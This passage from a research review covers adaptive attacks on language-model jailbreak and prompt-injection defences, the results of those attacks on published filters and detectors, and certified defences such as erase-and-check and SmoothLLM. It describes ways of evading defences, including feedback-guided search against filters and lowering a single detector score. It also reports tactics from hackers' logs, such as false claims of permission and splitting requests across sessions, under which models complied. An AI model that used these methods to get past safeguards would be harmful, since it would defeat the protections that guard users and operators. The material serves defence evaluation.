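A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new prompt injections, includes a fixed attack that succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked nearly perfect. Newly generated injections worked at least some of the time against most of the defences that did suppress the fixed attack.

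### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers who worked on image classifiers had already been through this. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting altered images. They considered three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the developer trained the detector but doesn't have it, so they train a similar one and attack that.
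- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even against the zero-knowledge attacker, who simply used a strong attack. The perfect-knowledge attacker beat all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

One of the ten was a separate network trained to tell altered digits from unaltered ones. It caught 98% of attacks that ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then treated the classifier and the detector as a single network with one extra label, "altered", whose score was

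$$G_{\text{altered}}=(D+1)\cdot\max_i Z_i$$

Here Zᵢ is the classifier's score for digit i, and D is the detector's score, which is positive for suspicious images. Suppose the highest digit score is 5. If D is 0.4, "altered" scores 7, so the combined network chooses it. If D is −0.4, "altered" scores 3, so the network chooses the digit. An attack that makes the combined network choose a wrong digit has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector.

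An ordinary gradient attack on the combined network succeeded every time. The altered images were an average distance of 2.31 from the originals, compared with 2.05 for attacks on an unprotected classifier, so the detector forced the attacker to make only slightly larger changes.

Carlini and Wagner warned that the most obvious way to combine the goals of fooling a model and evading its detector often made the detector look much stronger than it was. This seems to have happened later with perplexity filters, which looked much stronger when researchers added perplexity to GCG's loss than when they set a fixed limit on it.

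Athalye and colleagues broke seven more image defences in 2018. Almost no new defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, but nearly all had some kind of adaptive test by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from three leading conferences.

Developers of defences often tested them with an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others optimised a loss that didn't reliably measure whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have failed. One defence deliberately destroyed the useful information in the gradient, although searches that don't need a gradient can often still work.

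Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to beat the thirteen defences, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had used. They called the problem "methodological rather than technical". But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen, so they concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated and that somebody has to study each defence and tune an attack to it.

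They claimed only that the tests hadn't shown the thirteen defences to work, not that the ideas behind them were worthless. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training has held up better and still withstands adaptive attacks, though it scales poorly to large models.

### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers lost much of this experience when they turned to chatbots. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that adaptive testing is worse for language-model defences than it was for image defences a decade earlier. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

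All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how well each one does against the defended system, keeps the best, and uses them to make better proposals. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient: GCG proposes changes to individual tokens.
- Reinforcement learning: a language model proposes inputs, and training adjusts it to favour the kinds that score well.
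- Search: a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, guided by feedback from a critic model.
- People: more than 500 participants entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because a search can find inputs that fool an automated judge instead of the defence. Benchmarks and attacks differed between defences, so the results can't be used to rank all twelve.

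Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the search succeeded more than 95%. The third, RPO, adds a protective string that its developers found with gradients. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time, and GCG succeeded 96%.

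Three other defences train the model. Circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal representations of harmful content, failed on 100% of requests. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models to ignore instructions planted in data. StruQ failed in every case tested, and the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

Two more defences depend on the attacker not knowing something. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats failure as a sign that the model followed instructions in the input. The attack got past it every time. MELON runs an AI agent a second time without the user's real request. If the agent takes any of the same actions, they probably came from planted text. Keeping MELON secret helped, but not much. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with full details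 of it.

The remaining four are filters, trained to detect prompt injections. The researchers tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel booking. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Filter | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
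| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The attacker's search could use each filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback. Many of the planted texts that got through looked like routine office instructions, which a filter can't block without also blocking real ones. PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed only about half as many user tasks with it as without it. Some of its resistance may come from blocking so much.

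The results for GPT-5 Mini show how misleading a fixed attack can be. The fixed attack never succeeded on that model, with or without a defence, so anyone relying on it would have given the undefended model a perfect score. The search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, and between 47% and 81% of the time with the various defences added.

People did even better than the search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

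Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because these defences would have blocked their attacks by design in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most of the evidence for the broader family these defences belong to still comes from fixed benchmarks. Some developers have attacked their own systems, but nobody has yet run independent adaptive tests on the whole family.

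### Most of these attacks used no gradient from the target

Nasr and colleagues used GCG on only one of the twelve defences, RPO, and reinforcement learning did slightly better there, so these results do not show how powerful gradient-optimised strings are. They call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable", because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, and they generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. Their reinforcement learning does compute gradients, but only to train the attacker's own model.

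These defences are therefore vulnerable to optimisation in general. A gradient gives an attacker detailed information about which change to try next. A reply, a confidence score or a block decision gives less, but a capable language model can still use it to find effective changes.

Keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't prevent these attacks. They are also usually readable, so a filter that looks for gibberish will miss them.

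Later results are similar. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small open model, Qwen3 4B. All three did well against fixed attacks, but when the attacker revised the planted text after seeing the results, attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

### A defence broken and rebuilt

Gradient attacks can still work well when an attacker adapts them to a particular defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-examined JBShield, a detector that uses a model's activations to score each prompt on how toxic its content seems and how much it resembles a jailbreak. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for GCG on Llama 3 8B, even for a version of the attack adapted to the defence.

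JBShield gives each prompt a toxicity score and a jailbreak score, and an attacker has to lower only one of them to avoid detection. Derya and Sunar changed GCG's loss to both reduce the toxicity score and weaken the model's refusal. The best version succeeded 53.4% of the time, although all its prompts still had a high jailbreak score. JBShield also has a component that adjusts the model's activations to make the model refuse. With that component in place, the best success rate was 30.7%.

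These percentages leave out requests for which the search found no candidate suffix. The best version worked on 47 of all 100 requests. A simpler version that targeted only the toxicity score also worked on 47, so weakening refusal separately may have added little.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations line up with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It compares these with the typical values for a group of ordinary prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

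$$d=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

Here f is the list of 15 numbers, μ is the group's average, and Σ describes how the numbers vary, individually and together. With only one number, d would be the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average were 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.05, a prompt at 0.1 would have a distance of 4. With 15 numbers, the distance also reflects unusual combinations of values.

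RTV computes this distance from each prompt to a group of harmless prompts and a group of plain harmful ones, and flags any prompt far from both. Plain harmful requests therefore pass, as they did with Jain and colleagues' perplexity filters.

RTV caught all 164 prompts made to beat JBShield when its threshold was set for a false positive rate of about 5%, and 81% of them when it was set for 1%. Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. The attacker has to weaken the model's refusal while keeping the 15 numbers close to the harmless group, but weakening refusal tends to move them away from it.

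That is a more demanding test than many defences receive, but it leaves some obvious attacks untried. The search stopped after 600 steps per prompt, and most runs used nearly all of them. It was also limited to imitating harmless prompts, although RTV also passes prompts that resemble harmful ones. Imitating those might only lead to a refusal, but an independent attacker would want to check.

An attacker doesn't need to optimise against RTV to evade it. RTV detected only 58% of the fluent jailbreaks from PAIR, which wasn't adapted to the defence. All the tests used one model, and a 5% false positive rate is too high for blocking prompts on a busy service.

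### How much computing power should the attacker have?

Researchers disagree about whether a defence counts as protection if it makes an attack take 13 times as much computation. Jain and colleagues propose assuming that the attacker has limited computation and that important parts of the defence stay secret. They note that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID get much of their security from secret parameters, and argue that researchers have paid too little attention to such systems.

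Nasr and colleagues assume, as security researchers usually do, that the attacker knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. They accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but they don't consider it secure if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in 24 hours.

Guessing a 128-bit encryption key could take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Each extra bit doubles that number, so making an attack take 13 times as much work is equivalent to adding less than four bits to a key.

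To some extent, Jain and colleagues are asking a different question, whether a defence is worth running, from Nasr and colleagues, who want to know whether it can be broken at all. If a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, an attack that uses 100 of them for a day costs $7,200. That is far too much to spend on tricking a shop's chatbot into a $50 refund, but very little to spend on stealing a company's customer records.

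Evidence since 2023 has made it harder to rely on secrecy or on the amount of computation an attack requires. The GCG attack that Jain and colleagues tested took 513,000 model evaluations. When the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the search also ran other models to write and score its attempts. But far more people can run an attack that needs a few dozen queries.

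An attacker who computes a suffix on their own hardware can do so unobserved, but one who learns from a company's replies has to send it queries, which the company can log and check for repeated failures. This monitoring works less well if the attacker can practise on a similar system elsewhere.

### What filters are still worth

A filter that a determined attacker can beat may still stop people who copy attacks from the internet. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested how well combinations of defences do this. They started with 19 published attacks and 15 defences, then selected five representative attacks and looked for the best combinations. The table shows the average percentage by which three recommended combinations reduced attack success rates:

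| Combination | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless prompts rejected on the two newer models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% and 1.2% | None |
| Two input and two output guards | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% | 8.0% and 7.2% | 0.5 seconds |
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | 100% | 96.3% | 7.6% and 8.0% | 2.2 seconds |

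The harmless prompts were the alarming-sounding ones from XSTest, so ordinary users should see fewer rejections. The combinations also lowered a measure of answer quality by about 8% to 10% in the main tests, though the loss was smaller in most tests on the newer models.

A perplexity filter alone reduced attack success by only 19%. Adding it to the two input guards raised their reduction only from 86.7% to 90.2% and lowered answer quality somewhat further. These small gains aren't surprising, since few of the attacks relied on gibberish.

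Luo and Han chose attacks based on how well they worked on undefended models, and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at specific defences. In their study, PromptGuard alone reduced attack success by 54%, but Nasr and colleagues' search still succeeded 94% of the time against it, compared with 100% without a filter. One study tested jailbreaks and the other prompt injections, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the figures in the table are best read as estimates of protection against people who reuse published attacks.

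Many real attackers use simpler methods. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, analyses prompt logs that AI tools had left on hackers' computers. Most of the time, the hacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Others called the work a hacking competition or split it between sessions so that no single request looked alarming. The logs showed no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

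One group wrote its instructions with neutral verbs instead of openly malicious ones, and met almost no resistance. A keyword filter would probably have missed those instructions too.

Refusals sometimes came too late or made no difference. One person was building a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, and the model began to object only after it had delivered the basic version. Another hacker switched to a model without safeguards. But some refusals held, as when a model declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation.

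The logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so they are weak evidence of what more careful attackers do. They also concern hacking, where the same request may come from a criminal or from somebody paid to test a system. A filter that receives only the prompt can't check whether a claim of permission is true.

Filters can also force attackers to make more attempts. In one challenge in Nasr and colleagues' competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. If every submission had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about nine attempts on average without MELON and 250 with it. PromptGuard showed no such benefit in its challenge, where 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. Different people entered different numbers of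 attempts, so neither comparison is a controlled experiment.

A company has more chances to notice an attacker who makes more attempts, provided it keeps records and acts on them. Luo and Han mention that a provider may apply stricter filters to accounts flagged for repeated violations. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Biasini of Cisco Talos advises companies not to trust model guardrails. He wants them to log what AI agents do on their networks and to set up honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders.

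A simple filter can also work very well when the developer knows exactly what it has to catch. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a chatbot and changed its strategy based on the replies. It ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a check on the chatbot's answers, written in ordinary application code, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can work because the developer can give it the exact secrets to look for.

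## What can be proved about resistance?

A certificate is a proof that no attack in a stated class can defeat a defence, or that none can do so with more than a stated probability. Without one, a better search may still find an attack that defeats a defence that has passed every test so far. A certificate covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, but only within its class, so its value depends on how broad that class is. The main certificates for language models cover an attacker who adds or changes a limited number of tokens or characters, but not one who rewords the request.

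### Randomised smoothing for images

Randomised smoothing is the most successful way to certify large image classifiers. Instead of classifying an image once, the defender makes many copies, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\left[f(x+\text{noise})=c\right]$$

Here f is the original classifier, g is the smoothed one, and c stands for a possible label.

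Suppose 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph get the label "panda", and an attacker then alters the photograph slightly. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the two photographs are statistically very similar, so the share labelled "panda" can't fall far. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (who later helped introduce GCG) worked out exactly how far it can fall. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the copies gets the winning label, that label is safe against any alteration smaller than

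$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. A normally distributed quantity has probability p of being no more than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its average. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a certified distance of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker searches, so knowing the gradient doesn't help within that distance. But 0.64 is a short distance. Changing each of 150,000 inputs by 0.007, the step that made GoogLeNet mislabel a panda, moves an image by about 2.7. Adding more noise would extend the guarantee but also make the copies harder to classify. The defender has to estimate p from hundreds or thousands of copies, so in practice the certificate holds with high confidence, not certainty.

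Tokens have no in-between values, so defenders of language models can't add a little noise to them. Instead, they have deleted tokens, edited characters or hidden part of the prompt.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a procedure called erase-and-check. It needs a base filter, which can be any classifier that labels a text harmful or safe, and a maximum number of deletions, d:

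1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

For the proof, suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker adds a suffix of s tokens, where s is at most d.

- Deleting the last s tokens leaves exactly P.
- The filter flags P, so the procedure flags the attacked prompt.

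The suffix can be any string at all, including one that an attacker optimised against this very filter. The share of attacked prompts that the procedure catches is therefore at least the share of plain harmful requests that the filter catches:

$$\Pr[\text{procedure flags } P+\text{suffix}]\ \ge\ \Pr[\text{filter flags } P]$$

A defender can find the certified detection rate by running the filter on plain requests, without testing any attacks. Kumar and colleagues first used Llama 2 as the filter, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". It labelled 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench as harmful, so the procedure is certain to catch about 92% of them with any suffix of up to d tokens. They also trained DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, as a filter. It labelled as harmful all 120 of the AdvBench requests held out of its training.

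Erase-and-check's protection matters most when the filter is weak by itself. Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter, and 20-token suffixes got every harmful prompt past it. Erase-and-check with the same filter would have caught all of those prompts.

#### The number of checks

A 20-token suffix takes only 21 checks, one for the whole prompt and one for each deletion. The number grows quickly if the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. To cover three extra tokens scattered anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the defender has to try deleting every set of up to three tokens:

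$$1+\binom{100}{1}+\binom{100}{2}+\binom{100}{3}=166{,}751$$

| Where the attacker may add tokens, in a prompt of 100 | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3, scattered | 166,751 |
| Up to 6, scattered | about 1.3 billion |

Kumar and colleagues found that covering six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, even with the fast DistilBERT filter and harmless prompts averaging about 14 tokens. They knew of no attack that scatters its tokens this way, and defending against GCG's suffixes requires only the version that takes the least computation.

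#### False alarms

Extra checks also give the filter more chances to make a mistake. If each check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe prompt, 21 checks would flag

$$1-0.99^{21}\approx 19\%$$

of safe prompts. The measured rate was much lower. With Llama 2 and d = 20, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts, and with DistilBERT it passed 98%.

One reason is that the checks are far from independent. The shortened versions of "Describe the life and contributions of Marie Curie" are nearly the same text, so a filter that passes one will usually pass the others. Kumar and colleagues also told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear, or too short and incomplete, and they trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts labelled as safe. Finally, the safe prompts averaged only about 15 tokens, so 20 deletions would erase most of them entirely.

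ChatGPT wrote these prompts when asked for "safe and useful prompts", and real prompts are often longer and more sensitive. Deleting words can also make a harmless request look dangerous. For example, removing the last word from "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves a question that any filter ought to flag.

#### Why one flag is enough

Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote, whereas erase-and-check labels a prompt harmful if even one version is flagged. One flag is enough because attackers want harmful prompts labelled safe, and hardly anyone wants their own harmless question rejected. Kumar and colleagues calculated that if most versions had to be flagged, erase-and-check with d = 20 could certify suffixes of at most 10 tokens, because some tokens of a longer suffix would remain in at least half of the versions.

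Checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions gives up the certificate, but it still caught more than 90% of the GCG attacks on the DistilBERT filter. The version with exactly the suffix removed would be in the sample only 30% of the time, so the filter must often have recognised a request with part of the suffix still attached, or with a few words missing. These attacks targeted the filter alone, and an attacker who knew about the random checks might find suffixes that keep working after partial deletion.

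### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that GCG suffixes are fragile. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters at random could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. The defender usually doesn't know where a suffix is, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM edits the entire prompt:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, change a fixed percentage of the characters at random. The edits can replace scattered characters, replace a continuous stretch of them or insert new ones.
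3. Have the chatbot answer every copy, and have a judge decide whether each answer is a jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote, and return a random answer from the winning side.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. With more than six copies and scattered replacements, both rates fell below 1%. With only two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, the rates were 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

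Robey and colleagues also compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter on a standard set of requests, using ten copies with 5% of the characters edited. PAIR is the attack that has a language model rewrite the prompt in readable English:

| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
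| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter were equally good against GCG, and the filter needs far less computation. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, but PAIR still worked on nearly half of the requests to Vicuna.

The edits also reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing scores 50%, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defence. With ten copies and 5% of the characters replaced, it scored between 62.1% and 67.0%, depending on the kind of edit.

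Too many edits can appear to help the attacker. When 20% of the characters had changed, the chatbot often replied that the question made no sense. The judge for GCG attacks counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak, so it counted these replies too.

GCG can't attack SmoothLLM directly, because its random edits and vote have no useful gradient. Robey and colleagues therefore optimised suffixes against a similar defence that edits tokens and averages the losses, but these suffixes worked no better on SmoothLLM than ordinary ones. SmoothLLM's randomness resembles the stochastic gradients that Athalye and colleagues warned about in image defences, so the failure of one gradient attack is weak evidence that a search using only the chatbot's replies would also fail.

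### The binomial certificate

The certificate for SmoothLLM is a calculation about votes. Let α be the probability that the edits to one copy break the attack. The copies are edited independently, so the chance that the vote stops the attack is

$$\Pr[\text{defence holds}]=\sum_{b\,\ge\,N/2}\binom{N}{b}\,\alpha^{b}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-b}$$

Here b is the number of copies in which the edits break the attack. The sum is the chance of getting heads at least half the time in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. For ten copies, it gives:

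| Chance that one copy breaks the attack (α) | Chance that the defence holds |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.994 |
| 0.5 | 0.623 |
| 0.2 | 0.033 |

The middle figure is above a half because a five–five tie counts as a success for the defender. At α = 0.2, the vote weakens the defence, as it can in semantic smoothing.

These probabilities apply to one submission. SmoothLLM makes new random edits each time, so an attacker who can keep sending the same prompt would get past even the defence with a 0.994 success probability about once in 157 attempts.

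To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that suffixes are "k-unstable", meaning that an attack fails if at least k characters of its suffix change and works otherwise. Their attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Editing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, and on average about nine of those are in the suffix. α is about 0.99 if it takes five changes to break the attack, about 0.80 if it takes eight, and about 0.22 if it takes eleven.

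The SmoothLLM certificate is a much weaker guarantee than the one for erase-and-check because it depends on how fragile the suffix is, and the attacker chooses the suffix. Kumar and colleagues' proof for erase-and-check depends instead on how the filter classifies a plain request, which the defender can test in advance. The SmoothLLM proof doesn't rule out a suffix that still works after twenty typing errors. Such suffixes may well exist, since Ji and colleagues found GCG suffixes with a meaning that a paraphrase could preserve.

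### Allowing for suffixes that survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether real attacks are k-unstable. They made GCG and PAIR attacks from 500 harmful requests and changed more and more characters, using versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with 7 billion parameters. Success rates fell along a smooth curve instead of dropping to zero at some number of changes. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, the curve was roughly

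$$\text{success rate}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

This gives about 11% after three changes, 4% after six, and never less than 1.3%. Some of that 1.3% could be judging errors of the kind Robey and colleagues described. PAIR's success generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher, since a persuasive argument still works with a few spelling mistakes.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore relaxed the assumption. They call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with a probability of at most ε once k or more of its characters have changed. Setting ε to zero makes an attack with k changes certain to fail, as in the original certificate. The chance that one copy breaks the attack is then at least

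$$\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=k}^{E}\frac{\binom{s}{i}\binom{r}{E-i}}{\binom{s+r}{E}}$$

Here s is the number of characters in the suffix, r is the number in the rest of the prompt, and E is the number of characters edited. The fraction is the probability that exactly i of the E edits land in the suffix. This formula corrects a slip in Robey and colleagues' version, which has the number of edits where the first s should be.

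They worked through the case of an organisation that wants to stop at least 95% of attacks and sets ε at 0.05. According to the curve, six changes are enough to bring the success rate below 5%, so k = 6. In a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix, 24 random edits put at least six changes in the suffix about 97.8% of the time. This gives

$$\alpha\ge 0.95\times 0.978\approx 0.93$$

Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, for which the formula gives a success rate above 99.99%. In fact it gives 99.5% with only two.

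That is probably too optimistic, because the curve is an average over many suffixes. A 4% success rate after six changes could mean that every suffix survives 4% of the time, in which case the vote stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that 4% of suffixes survive every time, in which case no number of copies would stop those. The definition requires a limit on each suffix separately, so a defender would have to edit each one many times to see which case applies. Even then, the measurements would apply only to the sampled suffixes. An attacker who knew about SmoothLLM would look for suffixes that survive edits unusually often, and the threat model assumes the attacker does not adapt this way.

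### Hiding part of the prompt

A certificate can avoid assuming that an attack is fragile if the defence sometimes hides the whole attack. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a model many copies of a prompt and have it vote on whether the request is harmful. Each copy keeps the developer's instructions and a random selection of the user's tokens, which stay in their original positions. The model can't attend to the rest. Cheng and colleagues also trained the model to judge incomplete prompts, because ordinary models do this badly.

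Suppose the user's text has n tokens, each copy keeps h of them, and the attacker has changed R. The probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens is

$$P_{\text{clean}}=\binom{n-R}{h}\Big/\binom{n}{h}$$

The attacker can't influence the votes of clean copies. If a share p of the copies would have voted "harmful" before the change, at least p − (1 − P_clean) still will. The verdict is therefore safe if

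$$p+P_{\text{clean}}>\tfrac{3}{2}$$

When each copy keeps 10 of 50 tokens, P_clean is 0.637 for two changed tokens, 0.504 for three and 0.397 for four, so even a unanimous vote certifies at most three changes.

Cheng and colleagues use a looser condition, which requires the gap between the winning and losing shares to exceed 1 − 2P_clean, so their certified distances are not reliable as worst-case guarantees. In the same example, a unanimous vote would certify five changed tokens, although 69% of the copies would then contain at least one changed token and the attacker might be able to flip all of those votes.

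The experimental results don't depend on that condition. On Llama 3, the method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. It scored 94.1% for usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for smoothing with character edits.

Certifying a typical suffix this way would be much harder. If 20 of the 50 tokens are the attacker's, P_clean exceeds a half only when each copy keeps a single token. The model would have to judge a request one token at a time, much like a keyword filter, and certification would require more than 90% of the tokens to look harmful on their own. Erase-and-check can handle 20 tokens because it assumes they are at the end and needs only one of the shortened prompts to be flagged.

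### When the attack isn't a small edit

All of these proofs start from a harmful request with something added or changed. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, tested six defences against semantic jailbreaks, where the whole prompt is fluent role play or a hypothetical story. It used 100 such prompts, mostly from public forums, code repositories and research papers. The tests covered six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and produced 13,800 records.

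For each defence, they wrote down what has to be true of an attack for the defence to work. They then predicted what the results would look like if that assumption failed, before inspecting the data. Five of the defences faced single prompts:

| Defence | What it assumes about an attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | A few changed characters break it | 15.2% |
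| Erase-and-check | It is a short suffix after a recognisable request | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hiding words and having a model fill them in destroys it | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording destroys it | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | It is improbable text | 11.5% |

None of the defences made much difference on average. The erase-and-check results fit the prediction most clearly. The success rate was 13.16% whether the procedure could delete 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, even though the largest setting removed 198 tokens on average. If the attack had been in a suffix, longer deletions should have exposed more of the requests. In a role-play prompt, the harmful request is part of the story, so cutting off the end never leaves a plain version of it.

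Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens, has the model restore them, and votes over seven copies. It cut the jailbreak success rate on IBM's Granite 4.1 from 56% to 28%. On Microsoft's Phi-4 the rate rose from 24% to 36%, though the rise was not statistically significant. A model that is good at filling gaps can rebuild a jailbreak from the surrounding text.

SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38%. The paper suggests that spelling errors preserve the story's meaning but disrupt the wording that the model had learned to refuse. That would resemble what happened when Jain and colleagues broke up tokens. However, the increase would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the audit compared 30 pairs of models and defences without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one or two such results are to be expected.

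The sixth defence monitors a conversation and keeps a running total of how harmful each turn seems, much as Alshaalan and Rodrigues did for individual tokens. A classical theorem shows that this kind of total detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, provided that the scores rise on average once an attack begins. The test attacks spread harmful requests over four polite messages, so that no single message looked suspicious. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of those, compared with 15% of the rest.

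These failures don't contradict the theorems, because the prompts didn't meet the theorems' conditions. The attackers knew nothing about the defences and hadn't optimised against them, so an operator can't assume that attacks outside the certified class are rare or difficult to make.

The erase-and-check proof works because deleting tokens removes the attacker's additions and restores a request that the filter flags. If the attacker has also reworded the request so that the filter no longer flags it, deleting the suffix only restores a prompt that the filter would pass. The certified 92% therefore applies only to suffixes added to AdvBench's requests as written, and a defender would have to retest the filter on any other wording.
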